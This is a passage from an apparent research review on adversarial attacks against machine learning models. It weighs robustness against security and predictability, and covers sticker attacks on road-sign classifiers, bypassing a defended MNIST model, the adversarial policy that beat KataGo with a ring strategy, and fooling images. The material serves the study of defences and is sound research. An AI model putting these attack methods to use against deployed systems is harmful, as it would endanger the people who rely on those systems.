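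Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would be limited to imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the stream and will accept visible changes. A spammer writes each message from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The distance measures these papers use are also a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but is usually a large change by these measures.

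Gilmer and colleagues then tested the best defence known at the time for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Many researchers had failed to break it under the rule that no pixel may change by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues dropped this limit and changed only background pixels more than two steps from the strokes of the digit. Every digit stayed legible, but the model's accuracy against this attack was zero. Their second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the model's parameters, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

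In the simplest attack they consider, the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images makes this attack easier. If a defence raised the error rate on those images from 5 to 10 per cent, for example, the attacker would need an average of 10 tries instead of 20. Several of the defences they reviewed did raise that rate. They conclude that, without certainty about what attackers can do, more robustness "has no clear relationship to security".

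Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with part of this. His co-authors hold that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow thinks volume is mostly irrelevant and looks instead at whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. The resulting images occupy zero volume among all possible images, yet nearly every one fools an undefended model. An attacker can exploit these errors because the attacker can predict them.

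Goodfellow suggests choosing between models by estimating how often they will be attacked. In a comparison that Goodfellow's paper reproduces from earlier work, one defended model was better than an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1 per cent of cases. A second defended model was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and don't claim to know all the facts about the systems they mention. Their experiment tests one defence on small images of digits, and their failure in 2018 to find a realistic case for invisible changes doesn't prove that there are none. Their argument is narrower than its conclusion suggests, because they reject only the use of robustness to tiny changes as a stand-in for security. The filter that has to catch the pirated boxing match still needs robustness to cropping and re-filming, and they call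 lower error on heavily distorted images a necessary step towards security in cases like that.

### Secure but not robust

A secure system can contain a fragile model, since engineers have long built secure systems from insecure parts. They usually try to make an attack take more effort than it is worth, a principle known in computer security as work factor. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) applied this principle to machine learning after studying deployed systems with millions of users, with full access to the software and models.

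Many of the weaknesses attackers exploited were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, rather than in any single model. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the models after it had to act on data they weren't built for, and an attacker could gain control of the whole system. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this.

They also found that even attackers who knew every component, including the model's parameters, seldom succeeded at the first attempt. A system can therefore reduce the risk by locking out a user after several suspicious inputs. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of working. Over 100 attempts the attacker succeeds with a probability of 87 per cent, but a lockout after three attempts cuts this to 6 per cent, even though the model is exactly as fragile as before. The lockout stops helping if the attacker can open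 new accounts at will or practise on a copy of the model, so it depends on keeping the parameters secret.

Fragility can help the defender. In video, stickers or other physical objects made to fool the model tended to work in some frames and fail in others, and a system can treat that inconsistency as a sign of attack.

Evtimov and colleagues found it easier to put defensive programs around an unchanged model than to retrain the model to resist attacks. Some products stored data produced by an old version of the model, so engineers had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data. A known vulnerability in the model could remain for a long time, while engineers could patch the surrounding defences quickly.

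This is testimony from people who broke into real products, and it counts for more than another laboratory attack. But Evtimov and colleagues name no product and give no success rates, so nobody else can check how often the code was at fault or how many tries an attack took. The programs that screened inputs were less robust than the models they protected, and Evtimov and colleagues expect them to be vulnerable to adversarial examples too. They also expect the measures they recommend to work only for a limited time.

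### When a robust model is not worth its cost

Raff and colleagues turn the choice into a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust version gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Let c_n be the cost of an ordinary error and c_a the cost of an error that an attacker causes. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model works, and that the robust model errs no more often on attacked inputs than on others. The expected costs per input are:

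ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

robust model: [c_n(1 − p) + c_a p] × (1 − A + z)

Setting the two equal gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

z = c_a p A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p)

If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. In their example, an ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, so a robust model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth building. (Their printed general equation leaves out a factor of z, but the equal-cost rule is correct.)

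Robust training also costs more. Raff and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to over 1,000 times the computing of ordinary training. If D is the extra cost per input, a robust model saves money only when an error costs more than D / (pA − z). With the same 95 per cent and 1 per cent, a robust model that gives up half a percentage point of accuracy and adds one cent per input saves money only if each error costs more than $2.22. A model that gives up a whole point loses money however much an error costs.

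The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors caused by an attacker cost the same as ordinary ones. If they cost ten times as much, the same formula makes the robust model worth using down to 86.3 per cent accuracy. If they cost a hundred times as much, a robust model that is right less than half the time would still be the better choice. Raff and colleagues accept that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For instance, a borrower whom the bank approved by mistake may repay, while a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

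They also rate nine combinations of attack and attacker's knowledge. They consider only evasion, which uses altered inputs, realistic, and only when the attacker has partial or minimal knowledge of the model. They rate the theft of data or models as solvable by other means, poisoning as unrealistic, and any attack that needs full knowledge as impractical. These ratings rest on their own judgement about an average company.

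Their eight case studies give firmer support. Robust models seemed most useful after a break-in had already exposed the model, and where customers receive the software and can take it apart. The antivirus program Cylance is an example of the second case. Researchers worked out from the product which pieces of text it associated with harmless files. When they added that text to malicious files, Cylance accepted them.

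In the 2023 preprint of the paper, Raff and colleagues describe another case, in which thieves used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face check at a Chinese tax office and obtained $77 million through false invoices. They blame the decision to rely on faces and would have preferred fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key. Either would probably have been cheaper than a more robust face recogniser, but the case also shows that fooling a machine learning model can be very profitable.

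Raff and colleagues still advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to assess robustness now. They advise other companies to plan for it, because attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest route as other defences improve. None of their eight cases involves an assistant that reads strangers' emails and acts on them, where an attacker needs only to send a message. The share of attacks, p, could be much higher for such an assistant than for a face recogniser in a locked building.

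### The case for treating them as one property

The three properties often fail for the same reason. Raff and colleagues explain that ordinary models learn correlations that improve accuracy but don't reflect causes. Suppose the X-ray reader has learned to recognise a mark that one scanner prints in the corner of images from a ward with many sick patients. It will fail when the hospital replaces the scanner, the failure will surprise the staff, and anyone who learns about the mark can forge a diagnosis. Training the model to look at lungs would improve all three properties.

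Ordinary errors and attacks are also connected. Gilmer and colleagues cite a proof that, for one artificial dataset, any model with some error on ordinary inputs must also have errors close to most of the inputs it gets right. An attacker could reliably find those errors even when the model was wrong less than once in 100 million ordinary cases. No one has shown that the result carries over to real images. Evtimov and colleagues saw a different connection in products. Inputs that were merely unusual made later components behave in undefined ways, which revealed information useful to an attacker.

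Some definitions build one property into another. For example, one definition of robustness in the first section requires a model to "behave as expected". Zhou and colleagues quote the European Union's expert group on AI, which describes trust as a set of beliefs about a system's benevolence, competence, integrity, reliability and predictability. They add that predictability is essential to human control, because an overseer who can't anticipate failures won't know when to step in.

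The most developed version of the unified view comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), which is much older than current machine learning. In it, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. They sort the causes of failure, or faults, into one scheme that includes cosmic rays, programmers' mistakes and deliberate intrusions. Fog and stickers are both external faults in this scheme, one natural and one malicious. A vulnerability is an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm. They compare an intruder who exploits a vulnerability to a physical disturbance that gets through poor shielding.

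Avižienis and colleagues' theory of dependability treats robustness and security as separate properties. Dependability has five attributes: availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, and they state that it isn't a single attribute of dependability, although an earlier version of the theory, published in 1992, listed it as one. Robustness is a secondary attribute, meaning dependability with respect to external faults.

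The theory doesn't list predictability as an attribute, but the idea appears elsewhere in it. One of the four means of achieving dependability is fault forecasting, which estimates how many faults a system has and what they will cause. A "fail-controlled" system fails only in ways its specification allows, such as by going silent instead of sending wrong values. An X-ray reader that returned no answer for the unfamiliar scanner would be an example.

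Avižienis and colleagues also warn that attributes such as availability and safety can conflict. For example, a car that will not drive in fog is safer but less available. They saw no consensus yet on how to measure dependability and security, so their scheme relates the concepts without combining them into a single score.

### Words or measurements?

Part of the dispute is about what "robustness" means. Gilmer and colleagues can say that robustness has no clear relationship to security because the papers they criticise use the word to mean resistance to tiny changes. Raff and colleagues define a robust model as one that an adversary can't easily subvert, which makes robustness matter to security by definition. This part of the dispute would end if everyone measured robustness against whatever a real attacker would do to the inputs, because robustness would then be the same thing as security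 against altered inputs.

Predictability, robustness and security are separate properties, because one can change while the others stay the same. If a hospital tells its staff which scanner causes trouble for its scan-reading model, their forecasts of the model's behaviour improve, although the model and its defences haven't changed. A bank can lock attackers out after three attempts, which lowers their success rate but doesn't change the model's accuracy on altered payments. A thief who copies a cheque-reading model's parameters harms its security, but doesn't change its accuracy or how well a clerk can forecast its behaviour. Someone who tested only robustness would miss all three changes.

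Shared causes don't alter this. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors still test for them separately.

Goodfellow would also still disagree with his co-authors even if they agreed on all their terms. They accept the same definition of an adversarial example but differ over whether to measure errors by volume or by how easily an attacker can find them. The two methods can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

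None of these papers scores one set of systems on all three properties, so they don't show how often the properties go together in practice. If the scores did rise and fall together across many products, a buyer could run the cheapest test and infer the rest. The defended MNIST model is a reason for caution, because it had the best known score under one rule meant to measure robustness and scored zero under another.

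## Do adversarial attacks make a system's behaviour harder to predict?

Attacks make a system harder to predict for people who don't know about them, but often easier for people who do. Developers tend to think of the first group. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that build AI systems. All six worried that their systems might behave unpredictably, and four counted cyberattacks as a possible cause, even though these come from outside the system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* likewise includes adversarial examples, along with ambiguous instructions and failures to generalise, in the "lottery" people face when they can't anticipate where a system will work.

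This view depends partly on how predictability is defined. Vakkuri and colleagues call a system predictable if it acts how people think it should in a given situation. Nobody thinks a classifier should read a stop sign with stickers on it as a speed limit sign, so by this definition every successful attack makes the system unpredictable, even to the attacker who planned it. If predictability instead means how well an observer can forecast whether an attack will succeed, the answer differs between observers, and simple arithmetic can show by how much.

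### One attack and three forecasters

Suppose a road-sign classifier misreads 5 per cent of ordinary signs. Someone who knows only this rate should forecast a 95 per cent chance of success for every sign. Their average Brier loss (the squared gap between forecast and result) is then 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

A vandal then puts stickers on half the signs in a town, and the classifier misreads every sign that has one. The stickers are too faint to notice from a moving car. Three people forecast whether the classifier will read the next sign correctly.

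- The vandal knows which signs have stickers. For those, the vandal forecasts a 0 per cent chance of success and has no loss. For the others, the forecast is 95 per cent and the loss is 0.0475. The average is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.0475 = 0.024.
- A safety engineer knows that half the signs have stickers, but not which ones. The overall success rate is now ½ × 0.95 = 0.475, so the engineer forecasts 47.5 per cent for every sign. The loss is 0.475 × 0.525 = 0.249.
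- A driver hasn't heard about the stickers and still forecasts 95 per cent. On ordinary signs the loss is 0.0475. On signs with stickers it is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The average is ½ × 0.0475 + ½ × 0.9025 = 0.475.

The attack halves the vandal's loss, but makes the engineer's about five times larger and the driver's ten times larger. The engineer does hardly better than forecasting 50 per cent for everything, which would give a loss of 0.25, and the driver does much worse than that.

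The unpredictability score is the loss of the best forecaster with given information, so the driver's loss of 0.475 overstates how unpredictable the classifier is. Someone who knew as little about individual signs as the driver could reach 0.249 by forecasting 47.5 per cent. The other 0.226 comes from the driver's mistaken belief and equals the square of the gap between the driver's forecast and the true rate, (0.95 − 0.475)². The driver could remove it by counting the classifier's errors for a while, but that would never show which signs have stickers.

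Half is a very high share of inputs to be attacked. If only 1 per cent of signs had stickers, the losses would be 0.0470 for the vandal, 0.0560 for the engineer and 0.0561 for the driver, so the driver's ignorance would add almost nothing to the average loss. But the Brier loss does not weight errors by their consequences, and the vandal may have chosen the stop sign at the busiest junction in town, where a misreading is especially dangerous.

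### A partial defence

Now suppose the engineers retrain the classifier so that it misreads only half the signs with stickers, in no discernible pattern, and reads ordinary signs as well as before. The vandal's best forecast for a sign with a sticker is now 50 per cent, with a loss of 0.25, and the vandal's average loss rises to ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.0475 = 0.149.

| Forecaster | No attack | Attack always works | Attack works half the time |
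|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal, who knows which signs have stickers | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.149 |
| Engineer, who knows the share | 0.048 | 0.249 | 0.199 |
| Driver, who knows nothing of the attack | 0.048 | 0.475 | 0.250 |

Retraining has made the classifier more robust, raising the share of all signs it reads correctly from 47.5 to 72.5 per cent. The engineer and the driver can also predict it better than before, but it is more than six times less predictable for the vandal, who can no longer count on an error. This may benefit the defenders, but it would be a drawback if they had a camera that could spot stickers. They would then be predicting the classifier from the vandal's position and could no longer be sure which readings to discard.

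If an attack works with probability a, the best possible loss on a sign known to have a sticker is a(1 − a), which is highest when a is one half. As better defences lower a, the vandal's forecasts get worse until a reaches one half, then improve. When the classifier misreads only 5 per cent of signs with stickers, the stickers make no difference and the loss returns to 0.048. For someone who knows which signs have stickers, the classifier is harder to predict than before only if the attack works between 5 and 95 per cent of the time.

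Measured accuracies show a similar pattern. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked models that sort small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes. They trained one model in the ordinary way and another on images altered to fool it, which is called adversarial training. The strength of an attack is the most it can change any pixel, measured in steps of 1/255 of the full brightness range. The table gives each model's accuracy p at each strength, and the Brier loss, p(1 − p), of a forecaster who knows both the strength and p.

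| Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary model: accuracy | Loss | Adversarially trained model: accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 0.056 | 87.8% | 0.107 |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 0.036 | 83.2% | 0.140 |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.007 | 61.6% | 0.237 |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 0.007 | 14.2% | 0.122 |

The ordinary model is almost perfectly predictable under attack because it is almost always wrong. The adversarially trained model is far more accurate at 8/255, but a forecaster who knows only its success rate has a loss more than 30 times as large as for the ordinary model. These losses are upper limits, because a forecaster who could also tell easy photographs from hard ones might do better. Crawford and colleagues didn't score any forecasters.

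### Why the errors follow patterns

The vandal could predict errors so well because the stickers always worked. Someone without a copy of the classifier can also forecast errors well only if they follow patterns shared across models. Researchers used to see adversarial examples mostly as aberrations caused by the huge number of possible images or by chance irregularities in the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of them come from real patterns in the data that people can't see.

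Their definitions use a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the thing in the picture is. It is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds, with some γ > 0 in place of ρ, after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the rules allow:

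E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a small change to the image can reverse what it indicates. Ordinary training rewards a model only for classifying ordinary images correctly, so the model uses both robust and non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues picked a random label for each photograph in a training set, altered the photograph very slightly so that an ordinary model gave it that label, and then attached the label to it. To people, the collection would look mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "ship", for example. They trained a new model on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 it got 63.3 per cent right, whereas a model trained on the original photographs got 95.3 per cent and guessing would get 10 per cent.

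A small part of that accuracy could have come from visible features that the alterations happened to strengthen. A harder version of the experiment addressed this by giving every class one fixed wrong label. If every dog was labelled "frog", for example, anything the new model learned about the visible dog would lower its test score. The model still got 43.7 per cent right. With larger photographs from a simplified version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9 per cent for random labels and 64.4 per cent for fixed ones. The new models could have learned to do this only from the nearly invisible alterations, so the alterations must have contained patterns that real photographs of those classes also contain.

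This would explain why attacks transfer: an image altered to fool one model often fools another that was trained separately. Two models trained on similar photographs are likely to pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained models of five different designs on the mislabelled collection, and the designs that learned the most from it were also the ones the original attack fooled most often. An observer can therefore forecast some of a model's errors without access to it, by trying the altered images on a model of their own.

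### Weaknesses that models share and quirks of a single model

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples could have other causes, and noted that another researcher had already made some that didn't rely on non-robust features. The disagreement has continued, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are useful at all.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiments with mislabelled photographs and got similar results, 62.0 per cent for random labels and 33.4 per cent for fixed ones. They then looked for errors that don't come from shared patterns. For each model they attacked, they trained four more of the same design, which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. They showed these four models the original image and the altered one, and calculated:

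score = (distance between the four models' answers to the two images) / (typical distance between their answers to unaltered images from the two classes)

The answers are lists of probabilities, and the distance measures how much two lists differ. A score near 1 means the other models also classify the altered dog as something like a frog. A score near 0 means the change barely affects their answers, and the error is specific to one set of parameters. Crawford and colleagues call this kind of error an adversarial bug.

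Bugs were common in weak attacks on the ordinary model and almost absent in strong ones. When no pixel could change by more than 3/255, 39.6 per cent of the successful alterations scored below 0.1, compared with only 0.2 per cent at 8/255. On the adversarially trained model, bugs persisted in stronger attacks, making up 36.6 per cent of the successful alterations at 8/255 and 3.5 per cent at 32/255. New models also learned nothing useful from bugs. Crawford and colleagues built mislabelled datasets from alterations chosen to fool one model but not the others, and new models trained on them reached 11.3 and 7.8 per cent accuracy, about the same as guessing.

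Someone with a copy of the attacked model can find its bugs and predict its errors exactly. With only a similar model, they can predict errors that come from shared patterns but will miss the bugs. Stronger attacks are therefore easier to predict without a copy, because they succeed more often and rely more on weaknesses that other models share.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment that had pointed the other way. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues had built a dataset that contained mostly robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model. In the repeat, the model withstood weak attacks but classified only 2.0 per cent of images correctly at an attack strength of 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for the adversarially trained model. According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* took this kind of gap as a sign that robust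 features alone can't make a model robust. They disagree, because over 90 per cent of the successful alterations at that strength scored 0.1 or more. They think the model had gone back to using non-robust features. If so, its errors were still of the kind that other models share.

All of this evidence comes from small images of CIFAR-10 objects or house numbers, and from one family of model designs. Crawford and colleagues expect real adversarial examples to fall on a spectrum between shared weaknesses and bugs, and say their score may not work where repeated training runs produce very different models.

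*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that images altered to fool adversarially trained models transferred more widely to other models than images altered to fool ordinary models. It attributes this to adversarial training shifting a model's attention from local textures and backgrounds to whole objects, which most other models also use. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that transfer comes from non-robust features, since adversarial training is supposed to discourage those. The two explanations could both be right, because an attack can transfer through any feature that two models share, and attacks transferred well between models of closely related designs even after ordinary training. Publishing one robust model could therefore help attackers better predict the errors of others.

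### Attacks that choose the output

Some attackers want any error, but in a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. A vandal might want a car's classifier to label a stop sign "50 km/h" rather than "give way", because the car would still slow down for a give-way sign.

Crawford and colleagues ran targeted attacks with labels picked at random and changes of up to 16/255. The model gave the chosen label every time, and it still did so for 95.1 per cent of the altered images after the team flipped, cropped and slightly rotated them at random and shifted their colours. Someone who knew the chosen label could forecast the model's exact output with very little error, while someone who knew only that an image had been altered would have to guess among nine wrong labels. Under a strong targeted attack, the attacker can therefore forecast the exact output better than anyone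 could have without the attack.

The model gave images made to exploit bugs the attacker's chosen label 98.1 per cent of the time. After the random changes, it did so only 3.9 per cent of the time and returned to the correct label for 85.7 per cent of the images. An attacker who relies on a bug can therefore predict the output only if the image reaches the model exactly as sent. Bugs are probably a poor choice for stickers on a road sign, because a camera photographs the sign from a slightly different position every time.

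### The Go programs that lost to a weak opponent

The clearest case of an attack that was surprising at first and then became routine comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). It had learned by playing against itself, and before each move it searches ahead through possible continuations. The size of this search is measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

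Researchers trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could only play legal moves. During training it could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, but had no access to the parameters. Its training took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although human amateurs beat it easily. It won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, which badly misjudges the safety of large groups of its own stones when they form a ring.

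Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner and for analysing games since 2019, but no one had foreseen the weakness or, as far as Wang and colleagues know, exploited it. Ratings of playing strength also failed to predict the results, because they put every player on a single scale, whereas here amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beat KataGo, and KataGo beat professionals. In the games KataGo lost, its own estimate of its chance of winning was typically over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before its stones were captured.

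A forecaster who gave KataGo a 99 per cent chance of winning each of those 1,000 games would have had a Brier loss of about 0.95, close to the worst possible. A forecaster who knew the adversary's record and gave the adversary a 97.3 per cent chance of winning would have had a loss of 0.026. The two forecasters are in the same position as the driver and the vandal, and differ only in whether they know the adversary's record.

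The weakness was also repeatable. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying records of the adversary's games, without computer help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable. Others have used the strategy to beat several leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

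The adversary program itself transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are high for a player that loses to amateurs, but far below the human expert's. The expert could adapt the general idea to a new opponent, while the adversary kept modelling its opponent as KataGo.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

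The researchers found the ring strategy after they had defended KataGo against an earlier attack. Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version. A prediction of safety based on those games would have been wrong, because the next round of training produced the ring strategy.

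In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of practice games started from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits. The change to KataGo's training resembles the partial defence in the road-sign example. It made KataGo more robust, cutting the adversary's win rate from 97.3 to 47 per cent, but it raised the loss of a forecaster who knows that rate from 0.026 to 0.249.

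Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove Go AIs' weakness to adversarial attacks. Each worked against existing adversaries but failed against newly trained ones.

| Defence | Wins of an earlier adversary | Wins of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, in KataGo's own training up to May 2024 | None | 56% at 65,536 visits |
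| Nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary trained against each other in turn | A few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different kind of neural network, the vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Earlier Go programs used networks that process the board in small local patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might arise because such networks learn a rule for judging groups that fails when the group is large. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program that used a vision transformer instead, and it had the same weakness. They suspect the cause is training only through self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

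Most of the effective new strategies were variations on the ring, and human players find the differences easy to handle. After the first defence failed, an observer could reasonably have predicted that the next successful attack would involve a ring, but not what shape the ring would have. That prediction would sometimes have been wrong. One new adversary won 91 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits with an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so these results don't show how later versions would perform.

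### Forecasting an attack's success from its cost

If attack success rose steadily with the attacker's effort and fell steadily with the defender's, defenders could work out how much protection they need. In the Go experiments, more search helped KataGo, which lost 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, 82 per cent at one million and 72 per cent at ten million. But these results don't give a usable formula. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so their margin of error is more than ten percentage points either way. At ten million visits, each move also takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

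Attackers found it harder to turn extra effort into wins. Giving the original adversary more search helped only up to about 600 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of defence, with less than 5 per cent of the computing that went into training that version. The new adversary won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, where further training stopped helping. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at higher visits too, so a forecast of one adversary's progress based on the other's would have been badly wrong.

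Failing to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight of the nine did poorly against the KataGo versions they had trained to beat, which made those versions look robust. But the adversary from the last round beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

Defenders may still eventually gain the advantage in computing. Wang and colleagues found that the attacker needed more computing for each extra percentage point of wins against a version of KataGo trained on ring positions than against one without that training. They think much more of this training might make attacks require too much computing to be practical, and they leave precise scaling laws to future work. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known adversary took little computing, but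 that over their nine rounds the search for new attacks used 18 times as much computing as the defence.

For image classifiers, accuracy falls smoothly as the allowed change to the image grows, so a developer can forecast the effect of a known attack at an untested strength. This works only while attackers keep to the same kind of change, as the failure of the defended MNIST model showed.

### What the system will do and whether an attack will come

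For a single input, the chance of an error is:

chance of error = q × s + (1 − q) × e

Here q is the chance that someone has altered the input, s is the chance that the alteration works, and e is the ordinary error rate. Tests can measure e, and s for known attacks, but not q, which depends on what people outside the system want and how much effort or money an attack takes. By 2023, anyone who followed the research could say what would probably happen if an opponent used the ring strategy against KataGo, but they couldn't have learned from testing KataGo which opponent on a public server would try it.

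Unlike fog, attackers can react to forecasts. If a town announces that it will inspect its signs on Sunday mornings, a vandal can come on Sunday afternoon. Past attacks therefore predict q less reliably than past weather predicts fog.

Attackers are best placed to predict the system's behaviour because they know which inputs they have altered. If they have a copy of the model, they can also test an alteration before using it. Without a copy, they have to rely on attacks developed on another model also working on this one, so their predictions are less accurate.

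Developers can estimate s by attacking their own system, but only for the attacks they think of. They usually learn q late, from logs or complaints. This puts them in the safety engineer's position at best, unless they can detect altered inputs as they arrive.

An outside assessor is at first in the same position as the driver, because its training records predate the attack. Retraining it on newer records would correct its average forecast. To forecast single cases well, it would need a feature that distinguishes altered inputs from unaltered ones, and a careful attacker will try not to leave one.

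Users normally know neither q nor s, and may not know that attacks are possible. The section "Can people, or the system itself, tell which attacked inputs will fail?" covers whether users could spot altered inputs by looking, and whether a system's own confidence gives a warning more often than KataGo's did.

Publishing a weakness gives all of these observers the same information at once. Wang and colleagues sent game records to KataGo's main developer for use in training and posted many of them on a public website. The developers could then build practice positions from the ring, and any skilled enough Go player could use it to win.

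## Can people, or the system itself, tell which attacked inputs will fail?

People can often guess which wrong label a system gave an altered image if they already know it made a mistake and have a short list of labels to choose from. Spotting the failure in advance is harder. The system's confidence gives some warning of weak attacks, but an attacker can make that confidence misleading without changing any of the system's answers.

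### Guessing the machine's label

The best-known test of human foresight is *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019). (Zhenglong Zhou is not Lexin Zhou, the first author of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*.) Zhou and Firestone told online participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to guess which answer it gave. The eight experiments recruited 1,800 people, of whom 1,595 remained after the researchers excluded those who quit early or clicked through too fast.

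The images came from five published sets that researchers had made to fool image classifiers, without human viewers in mind. Some were "fooling images", patterns that resemble nothing in particular but which a classifier labels as, say, a bagel. One earlier paper called such images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Others were altered versions of recognisable things: handwritten digits with some pixels changed, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with an odd texture.

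In the first experiment, participants saw 48 fooling images, each with the machine's label and another drawn at random from the other 47 images. They picked the machine's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Zhou and Firestone reported most of the later results as the share of participants who beat chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate the average agreement, shown in the last column.

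| Images and choice | Chance | Participants above chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74.2% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 61.6% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "which did the machine choose?" | 2.1% | 88% | 10.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "what is this?" | 2.1% | 90% | 10.0% |
| Patterns like television static, pick one of eight to fit a label | 12.5% | 81% | 29.0% |
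| Altered digits, nine possible answers | 11.1% | 89% | 16.0% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 50% | 87% | 73.5% |
| Objects with an odd texture, two labels | 50% | 83% | 59.6% |

### How strong is the agreement?

The last two columns can look very different because they measure different things. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing gives one match on average, so a participant who matched the machine twice counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 per cent of participants would pass this test blindfolded. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the machine on half or more of the images.

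Brier loss lets us compare the participants' guesses with the forecasts in earlier sections. Someone who adopts a participant's guess, and knows how often such guesses are right, has a loss of 0.742 × 0.258 = 0.19 in the first experiment, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss. For the textured objects the loss is 0.24, so the guess helps very little.

The agreement also came from a minority of the images. On 21 of the 48 fooling images, agreement was at or below chance when people chose among all the labels. A few images looked like their label, such as the one that the machine called a chain-link fence. For many others, Dujmović and colleagues think people used a colour or a shape to rule out labels and then guessed. They ran five experiments to check.

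- In the first, 200 people labelled ten of the fooling images, with four labels to choose from. When the three wrong labels were random, agreement was 49.8 per cent. When the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the image, it fell to 28.5 per cent, and chance was 25. One image contained a glowing orange curve, which the machine called a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.
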